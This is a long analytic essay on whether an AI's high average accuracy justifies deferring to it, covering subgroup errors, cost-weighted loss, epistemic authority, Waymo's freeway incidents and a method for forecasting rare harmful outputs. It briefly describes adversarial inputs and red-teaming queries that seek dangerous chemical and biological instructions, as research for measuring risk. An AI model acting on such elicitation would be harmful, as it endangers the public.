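# Whether high average accuracy justifies deferring to AI

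## What an average accuracy figure tells you

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case they have to decide, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines AI more broadly, to include any machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The systems behind decision aids range from small programs that read one kind of image to general-purpose language models. On many tasks they make fewer mistakes than the people they advise, which seems to be a reason for those people to follow their recommendations.

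Deferring to an AI means adopting its answer instead of working out one's own. A doctor who reaches a diagnosis from an X-ray and then finds that the software agrees has not deferred. Overriding the AI means replacing its answer with a different one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the observable act of accepting or rejecting advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. People can apply these labels only once somebody knows the right answer. A person deciding whether to defer does not know it yet and has to go by the AI's record, which usually comes as a single number.

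### Measuring accuracy on a test set

Developers train a system on part of a collection of cases with known answers and hold back the rest as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the simple trick on which all of machine learning depends. Average accuracy is the share of test cases the system gets right, with every case counted equally. A system that answers 99,000 of 100,000 test cases correctly has an accuracy of 99% and an error rate, the share it gets wrong, of 1%.

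Testing a system on held-back cases stops it from scoring well by memorising the answers, but doesn't make the test resemble real-world cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, point out that researchers usually split their data at random, so the test cases follow the same distribution as the training cases by design. They regard this as a best-case scenario for the AI. They call such test cases in-distribution, and those that don't follow the training distribution out-of-distribution.

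Even on a well-made test, an accuracy score can describe two different things. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Among the 22 language models NIST analysed, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone deciding whether to defer to AI on a new case cares about generalized accuracy, which is relevant only insofar as the case belongs to that population.

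### Overall error as a weighted sum

Cases come in kinds, and a system can be good at one kind and bad at another. Suppose there are n kinds. Let p₁ be the share of all cases that belong to kind 1 and e₁ the error rate on that kind, and so on for the others. The overall error rate E is then

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

where the shares add up to 1. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), a paper on AI models for data in tables, states the same identity for any measure of loss and derives from it how the total moves when the shares change. With two kinds, the change in overall error equals the change in the second kind's share multiplied by the gap between the two error rates.

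You can learn little from the average error rate E about how an AI does on a rare kind of case. A kind that makes up 1% of cases adds at most one percentage point to E, even if the AI gets all of them wrong. An AI with 99% average accuracy could therefore be wrong on every case of that kind and right on all the others.

In a less extreme example, an AI and a human expert each work through the same 100,000 cases. The AI gets 1,000 wrong and the human 5,000. But 1,000 of the cases are of a rare kind, and the AI gets 600 of those wrong, while the human gets 100 wrong.

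| Kind of case | Cases | AI errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99,000 | 400 (0.4%) | 4,900 (4.9%) |
| Rare | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) |

The AI makes 1,000 errors in total, a fifth as many as the human, so anyone who has to pick one source for every case, and who minds all errors equally, should pick the AI. But 600 of the AI's errors fall on a rare kind of case that makes up 1% of the total, and the human makes only 100 errors on those cases. Following the human on the rare kind and the AI on the rest would give 100 + 400 = 500 errors, half as many as always following the AI.

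The reduction in errors depends on recognising the rare cases before anyone knows the answer, but recognition does not have to be perfect. Each rare case sent to the human avoids half an error on average (0.60 − 0.10), while each common case sent by mistake adds about 0.045 of an error. Someone who spots all 1,000 rare cases could also send about 11,000 common ones to the human before the gain disappeared. Someone who cannot tell the kinds apart and overrides the AI on a hunch increases errors on average.

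Whether people can learn to recognise the kind of task an AI fails on depends partly on the AI. Researchers who had tested 14 leading models observe in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that two systems with identical accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, which people can learn to route elsewhere, while another may fail on different tasks each time it runs, leaving no pattern to learn.

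Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to improve accuracy on real tasks by choosing between human and AI answers to each question. They gave human raters and AI models 3,957 questions on topics such as factual accuracy and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly, and committees of three raters, deciding by plurality, answered 62.5% correctly. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The team then built rules for choosing, most of them based on signals such as the model's confidence in its answer. Across 260 combinations of data set, signal and human-AI pairing, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two sources, even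 though the team had picked those rules after seeing the test results.

Two things limit what the study implies for the example above. Shi and colleagues kept only data sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that both people and AI could contribute, and the 12.7% therefore doesn't show how much people could add on a task the AI already does almost perfectly. Their rules also had to find the AI's errors mostly from confidence scores, whereas a rare kind of case may sometimes have a visible mark. Still, the gap between 78.0% and what the rules achieved is a reason not to assume that the 500-error policy is achievable just because the arithmetic allows it.

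### Where the weak spots come from

Ordinary training can be expected to produce uneven error rates like those in the example. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProME* that rare groups contribute little to that average. A model can therefore reach high overall accuracy by using a shortcut that works for the common groups. In one standard test, models identify kinds of bird in photographs, and the background is a useful clue except when a bird appears against an unusual one. Researchers in the area therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the system handles least well. In the running example, it is 40% for the AI and 90% for the human.

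*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a model that detected 98.1% of the 643 hip fractures in its test data. The model detected 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. Those 38 were 6% of the fractures but, by calculation from these rates, close to a third of the misses.

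Their second case, a model for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, is more worrying. It scored 0.87 overall on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of sick from healthy patients. For patients with a chest drain it scored 0.94, and for patients without one, 0.77. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. So the overall score came largely from patients whom doctors had already treated, and the model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them. A radiologist discovered this group only by going through the model's errors by hand and noticing what the missed cases had in common. NIST's risk framework treats breaking accuracy down by segments of the data as optional. Even when evaluators do it, the test needs enough rare cases. A random test of 1,000 cases from the running example would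 include about ten of the rare kind, too few for a firm estimate and easy to overlook.

### Four assumptions behind the average

A person who defers to an AI because it errs on only 1% of cases is making four assumptions, each of which can be false even if the 1% figure is correct: that all errors are about equally harmful, that future cases will be like the test cases, that nobody is choosing cases to make the AI fail, and that errors occur independently of one another.

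A tail error is rare but very harmful. Average accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful, so a fatal misdiagnosis and a harmless mislabelling each count as one error. The Princeton researchers write that engineers who build safety-critical systems may prefer a machine with frequent harmless faults to one with a few disastrous faults. In the running example, the AI would lose its advantage over the human if each error on the rare kind of case did enough harm.

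Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in an AI's training and test data and the cases it meets in use. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) defines it formally as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y, or P₁(y, x) ≠ P₂(y, x). An out-of-distribution case is one of a kind absent or scarce in the training and test data. Under distribution shift, we can no longer assume that the measured shares of each kind of case and the measured error rates carry over. The AI's 1% error rate would rise if, for instance, the rare kind of case became common.

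An adversarial error occurs when someone deliberately chooses or alters an input to make the AI fail. Groh's examples include a small sticker on a stop sign, which can fool a vision model while a human driver still sees a stop sign. An average accuracy figure assumes that cases arrive without regard to the AI's weaknesses, but an attacker can choose cases that exploit them. If an attacker submitted only cases of the rare kind, the AI would be wrong 60% of the time.

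Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. If errors are independent, when one party is wrong, another will usually be right. If 100 people judge the same case separately, each with a 1% chance of error, it is practically impossible for all of them to be wrong, but if they all defer to one AI with a 1% error rate, there is a 1% chance that they all are. When many separate decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that fail alike, the condition is called monoculture. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap in errors with a coefficient that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same cases. It was 0.41 between humans and AI models and 0.60 between the two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a second model is a weaker safeguard than a person of similar accuracy.

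### Two questions

In the running example, deferring to the AI prevents 4,000 errors that the human would have made, and it is hard to justify giving up such a large benefit over weak spots that nobody can locate in advance. But deferring also leaves in place 500 errors that a person could have avoided by knowing when to stop deferring. How much those 500 errors should count against deference depends on how serious the errors are, whether the four assumptions hold, and how well people recognise the cases where the AI is weak.

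EU legislators have assumed that a human check keeps its value as AI improves. The human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output". For systems on the Act's main high-risk list, the rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The power to override does not ensure that people use it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information, and finds that it persists with new AI tools.

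The value of checking an AI's answers depends on two rates. The catch rate is the chance that the checker corrects the AI when it is wrong, and the false-override rate is the chance that the checker replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, well below their 62.5% on all questions, and wrong on about 24% of the questions that Sonnet got right. As an AI becomes more accurate, the checker has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override. In the running example, a checker who caught all 1,000 of the AI's errors but wrongly overrode 1% of its 99,000 correct answers would add 990 new errors.

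## The argument for deferring to the more accurate source

The case for always deferring to an AI with a better record than yours has six premises:

1. The AI is right more often than you are on a set of test cases.
2. The case in front of you is like those test cases.
3. You have no reliable sign that this case is an exception.
4. All errors cost about the same.
5. Nobody is exploiting the fact that you defer.
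6. Your choice does not affect how other people fare.

If all six premises are true, you should adopt the AI's answer. The premises aren't specific to this case, so you should do the same whenever they are true.

Philosophers call the core of this reasoning the track-record argument. Their versions usually need only premises 1 to 3 because they are about what you should believe. Acting on the answer also requires premise 4, since the most likely answer is not always the safest one to act on. Premises 5 and 6 are needed because deferring is a policy, which an attacker can anticipate and many people may adopt at once.

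Premise 2 is vague because every case belongs to many classes. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) illustrate this with the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die in the following year. An insurer could start from the death rate for white men of his age. A damaged heart valve would raise it, a daily five-mile walk would lower it, and each rate would be correct for the class of men it described. In the running example, the AI is 99% accurate on cases in general and 40% accurate on the rare kind, and "like the test cases" could refer to either class.

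The match need not be exact, though. Grove and Meehl responded to clinicians who refused to use a formula developed on other people's patients. Suppose the formula was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies elsewhere, and you have no positive reason to think your patients are very different. They argue that even if its accuracy fell by 10% in your clinic, it would probably still be more accurate than you.

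### The price of siding with yourself

The track-record argument is strongest when the human and the AI disagree. In the running example, the AI gets 1,000 of the 100,000 cases wrong and the human gets 5,000 wrong. If each case is a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If both are wrong on b cases, the human is right in 1,000 − b disagreements and the AI is right in 5,000 − b. The AI is therefore right in 4,000 more disagreements than the human, whatever b is. If they never err on the same case, the AI is right in five out of six disagreements, and if their errors overlap, its share is higher.

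A human who sides with herself in a random tenth of the disagreements therefore adds 400 errors, and one who does so in half of them adds 2,000. She gains only if she chooses well when to overrule the AI. Since the odds are 5 to 1 or more in the AI's favour, she needs a sign that is over five times as common among the disagreements the AI gets wrong as among those it gets right. Whether a case is of the rare kind would easily meet this threshold. If she and the AI never err on the same case, 600 of the 1,000 disagreements that the AI gets wrong are of the rare kind (60%), compared with 100 of the 5,000 that it gets right (2%), a ratio of 30. A vague sense that the answer looks odd might not meet the threshold.

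### Replacing your reasons

The philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar argument about political authority. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Raz observed that in the cases where you accept an authority's judgment, your error rate falls to the authority's level. To reach that level overall, you have to let its judgment replace yours altogether.

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief to show that people who value their autonomy can still rationally believe on authority, including the authority of the Catholic Church. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises two of her theses. The first is that you are justified in treating someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. The second, preemptionism, is that once you treat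 someone as an authority, their belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question. Preemptionism requires you to stop basing your belief on your own reasons, but not to forget them.

Her account is broad enough to include machines. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange describes a version for machines, which he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, a reliable AI's output should replace the user's own reasons. He grants that the view is attractive, since some narrow systems are highly accurate and don't get tired, but he rejects it.

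The standard objection is that an authority can be badly wrong in a way that anyone could see. Suppose a doctor whose advice has always been good tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. Jäger, following Zagzebski, answers that you should stop treating the doctor as your medical authority. But you use your own knowledge about pills to reach that decision, so your reasons still matter, now as evidence about the doctor. According to Jäger, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann thinks a layperson can always check three things: whether other authorities disagree, whether the authority's reasoning contains a logical mistake, and whether the claim has consequences that another field shows to be false. Jäger points out that a bad authority may pass all three checks.

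In a subtler case, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain of authority, because the layperson has a method at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. The dispute makes little difference to someone deciding what to believe, because both sides agree that the layperson should trust her eyes, and premise 3 in the list above is false.

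The two sides disagree more about how to treat your own weak reasons. On the total-evidence view, the rival to preemption, an authority's word is one strong piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Jäger cites Katherine Dormandy's argument that if an authority believes something and you have a separate reason to believe it, the two together support it better than the authority's word alone. Preemptionists answer that the authority has probably considered your reason already, so you would be counting it twice. The total-evidence view seems right in principle, because some of your reasons will be new to the authority. But a weak reason that slightly lowers your confidence in an answer seldom makes the opposite answer likelier, so in most cases both views lead to the same choice. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties towards better-informed people would remain if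 we gave up preemption.

### Four conditions for withholding deference

Lange defends a total-evidence view, on which the user treats the AI's output as a contributory reason and combines it with other reasons. But he derives a simpler rule, under which the user defers by default and withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds.

| Condition | Premise in doubt | What the user has to know |
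|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated domain | 2 | Which cases people tested the AI on |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | 1 or 3 | The AI's record on cases of this sort |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | 3 | How accurate the other source is |
| The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider | 3 | What information the AI used |

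When none of the conditions holds, Lange's user does what a preemptionist would do. When one does hold, Lange suggests that the user either ask the AI for a new assessment that includes the missing reasons or weigh those reasons against the AI's conclusion. The two views therefore differ over exceptions, and the practical value of Lange's view depends on how well people identify them.

The third condition is less useful than it appears. Once an AI is better than the people it advises, few human experts are about as reliable, so the second opinion will often have to come from another AI. The overlap that Shi and colleagues measured suggests that two models will often be wrong on the same cases, and when they agree on a wrong answer, the user gets no warning.

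None of the four conditions bears on premises 4 to 6. Lange asks for stricter standards where safety is at stake, but a user could find that all four conditions are absent and still face one error that does more harm than a thousand others.

### The broken leg

Psychologists argued about exceptions to following an accurate rule for decades before the question came up for modern AI. Meehl's 1954 book comparing the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical rules contained the example that has dominated the subject since. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, a sociologist has an equation that gives a 0.84 probability that Professor X will go to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick with the equation.

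The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare. Grove and Meehl accept that a great many such facts, each rare, may together affect a sizeable share of cases. But they deny that most exceptions are like the broken leg. Anyone can confirm with near certainty that a man is in a hip cast, and everyone knows what a hip cast prevents. A parole board that makes an exception for a prisoner because he seems to have changed can't be sure that he has changed, or how the change will affect his behaviour.

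Grove and Meehl's evidence is a review of 136 studies that compared human predictions with mechanical ones, from simple cut-offs on one score to early artificial intelligence. The studies covered topics including medical diagnosis, parole violations, job success and bankruptcy. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was substantial, such as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, the mechanical method was more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the human judges were more accurate in 8. In most of the studies, the judges had all the information the formula used and more.

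Grove and Meehl conclude from these totals that judges must usually be wrong when they depart from the formula. Judge and formula have the same success rate where they agree, so if the judges were right in most of the disagreements, they would do better overall, and they don't. The conclusion follows for the 64 studies in which the formula did better. In the 64 near-ties, it follows only that judge and formula were right about equally often when they disagreed.

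Grove and Meehl also concede a gap in the argument. Many disagreements arise because people weigh ordinary facts poorly and inconsistently, not because they know a special fact such as a broken leg. Deliberate exceptions for such special facts might improve predictions, but the more common careless disagreements could hide the gain in the overall results. In that case, discouraging clinicians from making exceptions could make their predictions worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this, and thought that if it proved true, clinicians should learn to make exceptions only rarely and on very clear grounds.

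### What happened when people could improve on a rule

A more direct test is to show people the rule's answer and let them change it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, cite three works on this arrangement and report that people did worse than the rule alone. In one, Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality-test profiles. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the experts did worse even with its help.

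In a similar experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to judge which baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award. They told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and people who knew a lot did even worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had tried the arrangement in only a few settings. The rules were also much weaker than a good modern AI. But a rule that is wrong 30% of the time leaves many errors for a knowledgeable person to correct, and the experts still did worse than the rule.

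Dawes tested whether applicants who looked like exceptions to a statistical rule would impress his own colleagues. The rule was a cut-off based on grades and test scores, which he had found could screen out 55% of the applicants a graduate admissions committee had considered and rejected, without losing anyone it had accepted. He told the committee at Oregon that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly included some below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The test measured the committee's ratings rather than how the applicants would have done as students, but it shows how easily a case can look exceptional when it isn't compared with enough others.

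Dawes and colleagues offer an explanation for the pattern. Researchers can divide a person's judgments into a part that a weighted sum of the known facts reproduces, random inconsistency, and a consistent remainder, which should contain any intuition about unusual combinations of facts. Only the first part was related to accuracy.

The exceptions to this record, most of them medical, support Lange's fourth condition. Doctors who had taken a patient's history and examined the patient made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severe illness, and in another study doctors who saw the patients beat a diagnostic formula. Dawes and colleagues suggest that these doctors noticed things missing from the formula's data. In a business setting, Blattberg and Hoch found that managers had information their models lacked, and recommended giving equal weight to model and manager. But extra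 information did not guarantee better predictions. Human judges had it in most of the 136 studies, yet they clearly did better in only eight of the 136. The advantage can also be temporary, since a later version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, predicted better than doctors which intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital.

### Knowing when a condition holds

A person using one of these formulas could see all its inputs and be sure that a broken leg was not among them. A user of a modern AI often can't see everything that went into its answer. If the system has read the professor's medical records, its answer may already reflect the broken leg, and a user who then adjusts for the leg counts it twice. Lange fears the opposite mistake, that users impressed by an AI's record will assume it has considered everything they know. With a language model, the user can often resolve the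 uncertainty by stating the fact and asking again.

Errors are harder to detect when the user has no special fact to offer. Lange argues that we can question a human expert who hesitates, contradicts herself or departs from the accepted methods of her field. He calls these clues failure markers. AI systems, in his view, show no hesitation or self-doubt and don't have accessible reasoning. That claim is too strong for current language models, which write out reasoning and express doubt. But these clues are useful only if they appear sufficiently more often when the model is wrong. The rules that Shi and colleagues built, mostly from signals such as the model's confidence, brought no gain on average. Experiments on whether people notice an AI's failures without such rules have given mixed results.

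Lange's conditions also differ in how much skill they require. A hospital can find out that a fracture detector was tested only on adults and tell its staff not to use it on children, without anyone having to spot an error in an individual X-ray. Recurring errors are easier to find in a log of past cases than in the current case. The fourth condition depends most on the person handling the case. Lange adds that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to challenge the AI, and he hopes that looking out for exceptions will keep them in practice.

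He concludes that few current systems deserve deference by default. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and a way for users to detect that a condition holds. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

The first two requirements protect premises 1 and 2, since an old record may no longer describe the system or its cases. The third is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. If an AI is more accurate than its user and gives no usable sign of its errors, the user cannot identify the exceptions, so premise 3 is true and refusing to defer would add errors on average. An AI is more dangerous when its failures are invisible, but this justifies overriding it only if some errors do far more harm than others, someone is exploiting the user's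 trust, or other people are relying on the same system.

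## Rare errors with very large costs

The argument for deferring to the more accurate source assumes that all errors cost about the same. When they don't, the quantity to compare is expected loss, the average cost per case of the errors a source makes. To get the expected loss L, multiply each term in the formula for overall error by c, the cost of an error on that kind of case:

L = p₁e₁c₁ + p₂e₂c₂ + … + pₙeₙcₙ

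Suppose that in the running example an error on the rare kind of case costs 50 units and any other error costs 1.

| Who decides | Loss on common cases | Loss on rare cases | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on every case | 400 | 30,000 | 30,400 |
| Human on every case | 4,900 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Human on rare cases, AI on the rest | 400 | 5,000 | 5,400 |

The human errs five times as often as the AI but does only about a third as much harm. This assumes that a rare-kind error does 50 times the harm of a common one, which is an invented figure. People seldom know such ratios precisely, but often they don't need to. If the ratio is c, the AI and the human do equal harm when 400 + 600c = 4,900 + 100c, which gives c = 9. Someone who has to pick one source for every case, and is sure that the ratio is above nine, should pick the human whether it is 20 or 200.

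The harm an error would do also affects whether to act on a single answer. Suppose an AI reports that an X-ray shows no fracture, and that 97% of such reports are right. A missed fracture is a loss of 50 units, and an unnecessary second scan is a loss of 1. Acting on the report has an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units, while ordering the scan has an expected loss of 0.97. So the doctor should order the scan, even if she defers to the AI's estimate that there is probably no fracture. This calculation applies only if the 97% figure holds for patients like hers.

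Expected loss counts one accident that kills 100 people the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Some people think the single disaster is worse. It can also be worse for a hospital or company that would not survive it, since there would be no later cases to make up the loss. Anyone with either concern can assign a larger loss to the disaster and recalculate.

### What a clean test record can prove

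When errors are weighted by cost, the result depends heavily on rare cases, and tests contain few of those. In the running example, the AI's errors on rare cases make up 0.6% of its answers but 30,000 of its 30,400 units of loss. A random test of 1,000 cases would include about six of these errors, but could easily include three or ten by chance. The measured loss would then be about 150 or 500 units, compared with a true average of 304 for a test of that size.

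Rarer failures usually don't show up in a test. If an AI's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean trials can't rule out a rate of nearly three failures per thousand. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. The trials also have to be new cases of the kind the AI will handle in use, so running the same 1,000 questions again adds nothing.

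*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

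The calculation uses only the car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who has reworked the problem argues that this is unrealistic, since nobody would build such a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Test miles then add to that confidence. But the researcher also finds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the initial confidence. The trials alone therefore support only the 3/n bound. A claim of a much lower failure rate needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, which the person deferring to it may not have.

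### Waymo's streets and freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its passengers defer completely to the software, since nobody is at the wheel to override it. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. Even driving that far without a death would show only that the death rate was probably no higher than the 2013 average for human drivers.

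Injuries are much more common, so the record is long enough to show a clear difference. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. From its figures, that works out to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58. Waymo warns that no comparison is perfectly like for like. For example, it raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Weighting crashes by severity favours the AI here, because the reduction is larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general.

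On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

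The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A day later another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and a spokesman told KQED that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also filed two recalls. One concerned closed lanes and had no permanent fix by the end of the month, and the other concerned officers directing traffic by hand.

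None of this changes the 82% figure. Waymo said that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and a comparison of crashes counts an event without a crash as no loss. But each time a car drove into a lane where people might have been working, there was some chance that it would kill one of them, and that chance belongs in the expected loss even when nobody is hurt. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is little evidence either way about freeway driving.

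The November incidents also show why a repair is weak evidence that a rare failure has gone. Engineers had corrected the failure they had seen, but the cars entered closed lanes again. Similarly, Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix. Because a repair changes the system, the count of trials without a failure starts again, and it grows slowly when cars rarely meet the situation.

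The incidents don't show that Waymo cars are worse than people on freeways. Human drivers enter work zones too, and a comparison would need both rates. But the regulator could choose a sensible policy without that comparison. It took the AI off freeways, where its record was weak, and let it keep driving on city streets, where its record was strong. This is the policy in the last row of the table above, and it was feasible because anyone can tell a freeway from a city street in advance.

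### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Near misses can help engineers judge the risk of a disaster before one happens. For example, the number of cars that enter closed lanes without hitting anyone gives them some idea of how often a death is possible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a similar idea to estimate how often language models will do something harmful that they did not do in testing.

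A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer in a test might produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a particular harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a specific harmful answer, by using the probability the model assigns to it. These estimates show how likely the model was to fail on each query, even if it never failed in the test.

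Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. To forecast how much worse, the researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

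The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. It should reach −2.25 at 10,000 queries, a probability of about 0.6%, and about −1.69 at 100,000 queries, or 2%. The model would probably pass the test without a harmful answer, but among 100,000 queries it would meet one that produces a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

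Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a decision based on expected loss, which is proportional to the failure rate. In the running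 example, a cost ratio of nine was enough to make the human as good a choice as the AI.

The method assumes that the queries a deployed model receives come from the same distribution as the test queries. The researchers point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may use it for new purposes. The method also assumes that the test includes scores extreme enough to follow a straight line. Because the forecast depends on only ten points, chance differences between test sets can change it greatly. The researchers checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, while widely used models answer billions of queries a day. They expect the line to continue that far but have not shown that it does.

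The method also works only for harmful behaviour that someone has already identified. It can forecast how often a model will give instructions for making chlorine gas because a tester can recognise those instructions. It could not have revealed that a hospital's software missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients until someone thought to check that group.

### People have tail errors too

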